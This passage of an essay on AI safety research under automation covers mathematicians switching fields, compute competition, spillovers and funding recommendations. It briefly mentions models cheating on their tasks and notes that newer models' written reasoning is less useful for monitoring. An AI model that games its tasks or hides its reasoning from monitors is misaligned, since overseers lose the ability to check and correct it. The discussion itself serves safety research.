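If AI takes over work in mathematics and other sciences, some researchers may look for new fields. Safety research could benefit from them, but the evidence so far is anecdotal and not very encouraging. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 discussion on LessWrong, an academic mathematician reports that senior colleagues are leaving for leading AI companies, some without having considered whether AI could threaten humanity. If most of those who leave mathematics work on capabilities, they will widen the gap between capabilities and safety research.

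Mathematicians who want to work on safety may struggle to find a suitable problem. One participant in the discussion has started a public collection of open problems for them, with more than 100 pages of material that AI systems helped write. Others object that many of the math problems in AI safety are too vague or too hard. The mathematician who began the discussion thinks it would be much easier to persuade colleagues not to join the leading AI companies than to recruit them into alignment research.

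Jacob Tsimerman may be an example of a mathematician who switched to safety, but accounts of his move conflict. A participant writes that he left to work on safety at OpenAI, whereas Quanta Magazine reported that he went to Google DeepMind.

Newcomers also need jobs and people to train them. Apollo Research planned to grow its new San Francisco office from three people in May 2026 to more than ten by the end of the year. A few offices of that size could hire only a small fraction of the mathematicians who might want to move. Carlsmith notes that alignment is a young field with few experts who can give feedback. He is writing about training AI systems, but human beginners need the same experts.

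It isn't yet clear whether AI is reducing the number of junior posts in safety research. The trials give some reason for concern, because designing and testing a training method for one known problem would be a good project for a beginner. An agent in Chen and colleagues' trial cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. But both trials came partly out of the Anthropic Fellows Program, which helps people enter safety research, and automation created work for these newcomers, who built and studied the automated researchers.

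### Whether the two fields help each other

Safety and capabilities research compete for compute and staff, but results from one can help the other. Carlsmith points out that methods for judging work that people can't easily check are central to both. A method that stops a model from cheating on its tasks makes the model safer and more useful. More capable models also do better safety research.

Spillovers from capabilities research could offset some of the disadvantages in the illustration. Suppose safety output is also multiplied by capabilities output raised to the power φ. With three times the safety labour and unchanged compute, a φ of about 0.17 would be enough for safety research to keep pace. If safety research also lost half its compute, φ would have to be about 0.39. Any spillover from safety to capabilities research would speed up capabilities research and raise these thresholds.

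Progress in capabilities can also undo safety work. Companies now detect many problems by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. When written reasoning becomes less informative, researchers need new methods to detect as much as they did before. Bowkis and colleagues add that more capable systems have more ways to misbehave, so there is more to test for.

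Safety measures also take time to put into practice. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, use "adaptation lag" for safety and governance measures falling behind rapidly changing capabilities. They write that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. If capabilities advance twice as fast as before, as METR estimated for Anthropic, people planning a two-year project have to anticipate four years of progress at the old pace. AI can shorten the research in such a project, but probably not the time governments need to pass laws.

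On balance, safety and capabilities research seem to benefit from each other's discoveries but compete for the same resources. A company that puts all its effort into capabilities will get better automated safety researchers, but they will have less time and compute, and harder systems to study.

### What companies and funders could do

Companies could reserve compute for safety research before automation makes that compute more valuable for other work. The Soviet influx shows the danger of adding researchers without adding the resources they need. Reserving compute may reduce capabilities output only slightly. If safety research has 10 percent of a company's research compute, doubling that share would raise safety output by 23 percent and lower capabilities output by 7 percent, using the values in the illustration.

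A steady commitment of compute to safety research would be better than a sudden one. A promise tied to one team or one year's plans could leave safety researchers without support later, as happened to young scientists hired while the budget of the National Institutes of Health was doubling.

Funders could pay for posts that newcomers can keep, since the shortage of posts after the Soviet influx seems to have hurt young mathematicians most. Goolsbee found that some research funding goes into higher pay. If AI leaves many mathematicians looking for work, less of the money than usual might go into pay, and it could buy more research. The newcomers would still need time to retrain, as mathematicians leaving Soviet-style topics probably did.

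Funders could also pay experienced safety researchers to supervise newcomers, because a job alone will not teach them which problems matter. Students in Germany did much better in departments with good professors. Automation may make supervision easier if it takes over some of the experienced researchers' routine experiments.

Companies could pair people with AI systems on the parts of safety research that are hardest to score. Among exposed Americans, those who wrote papers with Soviet émigrés did better than the rest, although the émigrés may have chosen strong partners. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that people add little by proposing training methods for problems that already have benchmarks. They may add more by designing new evaluations and looking for shared flaws in the evidence. Chen and colleagues suggest, for instance, building tools that turn a few examples of a newly discovered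 failure into a realistic test.

Research groups can also let outsiders take part, since new inventors did most to expand the émigré chemists' fields. Wen and colleagues have published their code, as have Chen and colleagues, so a mathematician without a post at an AI company can use the same tools. Repeating the earlier trial would cost about $18,000, which is expensive for most individuals, but funders could cover it.
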